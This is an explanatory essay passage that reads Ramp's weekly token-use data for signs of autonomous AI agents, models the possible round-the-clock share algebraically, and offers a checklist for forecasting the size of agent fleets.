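Autonomous agents can run every day, so a large fleet of them should use tokens on Sundays. On 30 November 2026, Ramp's economists tested this with data from Ramp's customers. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 per cent share of ordinary company card transactions. Ramp concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

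The figures don't rule out a sizeable amount of round-the-clock work. If a is the share of tokens that agents use evenly through the week, and s is Sunday's share of all other use, then:

Sunday's share = a ÷ 7 + (1 − a) × s

Nobody knows s, but a few values show the range:

| Sunday's share of other use | Round-the-clock share, late 2025 | Round-the-clock share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
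| 0% | 69% | 44% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| 6.5%, as for card transactions | 42% | None |

So up to 44 per cent of token use could still be spread evenly across the week, although this would require everyone else to stop completely on Sundays. If s stayed the same, the round-the-clock share drops in every row, which makes the fall harder to explain away. But s may have changed. If many early heavy users were start-ups whose staff worked at weekends, Sunday's share would fall as more conventional companies joined, without any change in how many agents ran alone.

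Sunday use may also have grown even though its share of weekly use fell. If total weekly use rose fivefold between the two periods, Sunday use rose 3.2-fold. The number of agents running on weekends could have multiplied while weekday use grew faster.

A commenter on Kharazian's version of the article pointed out that customers send most of their requests on weekdays. An agent that closed every support ticket without human help would therefore still be busiest from Monday to Friday. The commenter suggested recording who started each session and who acted on its result, which would test autonomy directly. Ramp's data also cover only its own customers, not what agents do inside OpenAI or Anthropic, where a large internal fleet would probably appear first.

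Token counts alone can exaggerate how independently agents work. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion for people, or 84 per cent of the total. But most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read, and the count doesn't show whether an employee started the agent for a task or it ran unattended for days. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Such delegation fits Ramp's picture of people deciding what the agents do.

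### A checklist for fleet forecasts

1. Whose fleet is it? For a customer, check the budget and the price. For a laboratory, check its chips and the share it can spare from training and customers.
2. Which model do the copies run, and can that model do the work in question?
3. How many chips and how much memory and power does the fleet need, compared with what exists or is on order?
4. Does the forecast use today's rents and token prices for a fleet large enough to change them?
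5. If the ability is new, how much inference does each copy need, and how long would a small first fleet take to grow?
6. What happens to the result if λ is 0.5 instead of 1, or if only the first 10,000 copies can work together?
7. Who will pay for the work, and how does the required revenue compare with current spending?
8. Is there evidence that agents already do this work without someone starting and checking each job?
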